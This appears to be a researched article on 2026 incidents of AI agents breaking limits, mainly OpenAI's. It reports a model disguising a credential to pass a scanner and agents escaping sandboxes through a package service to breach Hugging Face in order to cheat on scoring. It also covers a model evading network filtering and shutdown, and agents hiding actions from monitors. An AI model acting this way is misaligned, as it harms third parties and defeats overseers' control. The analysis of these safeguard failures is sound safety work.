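In another task, the model disguised a credential to get it past a scanner that had blocked its first attempt. OpenAI concluded that checking actions one at a time isn't enough, as Mitchell and colleagues had argued.

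OpenAI paused internal access, trained the model to remember instructions better over long sessions, and added a monitor that reads the whole session and can pause it. When OpenAI replayed some of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions. OpenAI rated the ones they missed as low severity. In one of those, the model issued a command that would have stopped every program it had permission to stop on that machine, but the command timed out, so the rating partly reflects how things turned out. OpenAI restored limited access and said it had seen no serious circumvention in the weeks since.

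### The break-in at Hugging Face

On the day OpenAI published that account, its investigators found evidence linking other OpenAI agents to an attack on Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. OpenAI had been running ExploitGym, a test of how well models can attack software. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, sent three people to study the agents' behaviour. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them from one another. About 700 of the agents joined the attack.

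OpenAI had told each agent to use only one specified vulnerability and had put the agents in sandboxes without direct internet access. But the agents could reach a shared service that supplied software packages and was connected to the internet. The agents left one another messages on this service, using only the access they needed to install packages, and exploited previously unknown flaws in it to get online. They then ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and copied some private data.

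Many of the agents had tasks with no solution. According to OpenAI's technical report, no model had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks the agents discussed on their message board were among these. Agents that were stuck looked for ways to cheat. Within hours they could work out the answers, but they believed the scoring system would check how they had obtained them. Wijk and colleagues think the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked. OpenAI's version of the scoring system didn't make that check, so the attack gained the agents nothing.

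The agents' written reasoning shows that many recognised they were out of bounds. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) quotes one agent that called the attack "arguably unauthorized" and then added, "Yet goal solution." Some agents refused to take part, but of the 533 that had been on the message board for at least four hours when the attack began, over 90% joined in.

OpenAI had left off several safeguards that it gives customers. It switched off the classifiers that block dangerous cyber work so that it could measure the models' full capabilities. The agents also ran without Codex's standing instructions, the Auto-review model or the monitors that read a model's reasoning. OpenAI later found in tests that its production harness and instructions could make models over 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym, and that Auto-review would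 have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run it examined.

A hundredfold reduction would still have left seven of the 700 attackers, and this attack grew quickly after one agent shared a discovery with the others. Fewer agents might also have meant no message board and no attack. The tests don't show which would have happened.

People also missed chances to stop it. A team at OpenAI noticed the message board and some forbidden internet access in late May. On 27 June a security tool raised an alert, but the staff on call advised that the test didn't need to stop. On 5 July responders found that agents had gained administrator control of the package service. They closed that route, rebuilt the service and let the tests resume on 7 July. The next day, agents built a new message board. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) says OpenAI failed to act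 on several warnings, and OpenAI accepts that some of them should have led to an earlier response. Giving staff the power to stop a test is of limited use if they don't recognise what an alert means.

### Two pauses

OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026) that it had paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned run stayed on hold. The company also tightened its sandboxes and network limits, and began requiring monitors on all training and testing in which its more capable models use tools. If staff can't establish within 30 minutes that a top-level alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the work. It estimates that monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the work being monitored.

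The break-in was only one reason for the safeguards. OpenAI told reporters that they were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically" (Fortune, 2026), and it also cited evidence that its forthcoming Astra model might have dangerous hacking abilities.

The new limits lasted about a month. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that on 20 September a research model found a gap in the filtering around a restricted training environment and used it to reach an outside chatbot. Forkast's *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (2026) adds that the monitors flagged the breach within 15 minutes, but the automatic shutdown failed and the model ran for another two and a half hours. OpenAI again paused training of its most advanced models.

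OpenAI resumed frontier training on 1 October, this time without internet access. Agents can instead browse an "offline world" of stored web pages, according to Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*. OpenAI had previously kept a few connections for tasks such as logging and authentication. When it had its own agents attack those services, they found flaws in almost every one, Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* reports. METR and Redwood found more, including one that let agents hide hundreds of actions from the monitors, according to The Insider's *OpenAI возобновила обучение самых мощных ИИ-моделей, отключив их от интернета*. OpenAI says it has fixed them, but it hasn't set out what would justify reconnecting the models.

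### Three diagnoses, and a fourth from OpenAI

| Incident | Instruction broken | Enforced limit that failed | Missing limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replit | Code freeze; show changes first | None reported | Separate live and development databases |
| Kiro | None reported | Access role, set too broadly | Mandatory peer review, on some accounts |
| Long-running model | Post only to Slack | Sandbox; credential scanner | Monitoring of whole sessions |
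| Hugging Face | Use only the specified vulnerability | Network isolation | Customer safeguards; reasoning monitors |
| September escape | None reported | Network filtering; automatic shutdown | None reported |

The last column supports the view that firms simply apply too few limits, but the September escape suggests that this is not the full explanation. OpenAI had already built monitors and reviewers that it did not use when its agents breached Hugging Face, and it estimates that its current monitors would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach. By September, OpenAI had added monitors, and they worked, but the model still got out and kept running.

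Another explanation is that firms and users mistake instructions for enforced constraints. This fits the Replit case very well but is less convincing for OpenAI, which had built sandboxes because it didn't expect instructions to be enough.

The remaining possibility, that the enforced constraints were themselves inadequate, best fits OpenAI's three incidents. This doesn't make enforcement the wrong approach, since agents without a sandbox would have had less to overcome. But an enforced constraint holds against whatever a model tries only if the software that applies it has no flaw the model can find. That was a safe assumption when models gave up at the first barrier, but it is much less safe for a model that will spend an hour looking for a gap.

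OpenAI's answer is to use several independent controls for each purpose. Suppose an agent has a 1% chance of getting through each of two barriers. If the barriers are independent, it gets through both about once in 10,000 attempts. If both depend on the same package service, one flaw in that service defeats both, and the chance of getting through both stays close to 1%. The shop's developer has the same problem on a smaller scale whenever a sandbox allows connections to a service that can reach the live database.

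OpenAI also now favours an explanation of the Hugging Face break-in that concerns the models' alignment rather than the limits on them. In *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models*, the company says it first saw the break-in mainly as a security issue but now thinks the models were resorting to misaligned strategies on hard tasks. When it reviewed earlier training, it found that models had sometimes been rewarded for probing their surroundings and getting around obstacles. It now plans to reward them for recognising when a task is impossible and stopping.

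This explanation and the third can both be true. Training made the agents more persistent, and the sandbox failed to contain them. Most firms can address only the containment problem, though, because a company that buys an agent can't retrain it but can control what it can access.

### Why the cases can't give a rate

These incidents don't show how often agents break limits, because nobody reports how many runs ended without trouble. A sandbox that blocks a bad command doesn't make the news, so a collection of accidents will always make limits look less reliable than they are. Dividing the 700 attackers by the tens of thousands of agents that OpenAI launched wouldn't give a valid rate either, because the attackers copied one another and are closer to one accident than to 700.

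Some accidents also go unreported. Lemkin posted about his on X, where he has an audience, but a less prominent developer might have restored the database and said nothing. The public knows about Kiro because employees talked to a newspaper. California sued OpenAI in November 2026. Sài Gòn Giải Phóng's *Bang California kiện OpenAI vì vi phạm an ninh mạng*, citing NBC News, reports the state's allegation that OpenAI admitted to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had made only 27 of them public.

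Incident databases inherit these gaps and can add errors. The OECD builds its incident database from news reports. Its entry *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data* (2025) describes permanent data loss, although Lemkin got his data back.

The Hugging Face case is by far the best examined, but the outside inquiry was narrow. The investigators spent six days at OpenAI, which set the period they studied and could redact non-public information. Their remit didn't cover how well the safeguards worked, so the claims about what Auto-review and the monitors would have caught come only from OpenAI. Because there was too much material to read by hand, the investigators relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack, to analyse it. Wijk and colleagues saw no sign that the model lied to them, but they couldn't rule that out.

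### Whether firms changed what they do

OpenAI clearly took constraints seriously. It stopped training twice, gave up computing power to monitoring, and cut its most advanced models off from the internet during training. These steps delay products, and a firm that only wanted to look careful could have chosen less disruptive ones. Outside testers METR and Redwood also examined part of the result and found flaws that OpenAI then had to fix.

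The large changes came after another company had reported a break-in, although OpenAI had received private warnings in May, June and early July. After each warning, the work continued or resumed within days. OECD's *OpenAI Disbands AI Risk Oversight Team Amid Safety Concerns and Past Incident* (2026), a machine-written summary of a news article, says that in August OpenAI dissolved the team responsible for monitoring catastrophic risks and gave its duties to other groups. That may have weakened oversight, depending on how those groups do the work.

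The evidence for Replit and Amazon comes mostly from their own announcements. Replit's separation of databases changed its product, so customers would notice if it didn't exist. Amazon's peer review is internal, so outsiders can't see whether engineers follow it.

Replit and OpenAI responded mainly by restricting what agents can access, and OpenAI added automated monitoring. Only Amazon responded by requiring another person's approval. In August, the month OpenAI announced its first pause, Anthropic stopped making human approval the default in Claude Code for most of its customers. The incidents seem to have moved firms towards the enforcement reading without reviving the idea that a person should approve each action.

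OpenAI's strictest new rule also covers only its own research. *Securing our frontier model training environment* distinguishes research settings from those in which customers use OpenAI's released models. Customers' agents can still go online, and customers still have to decide which passwords their agents can access.
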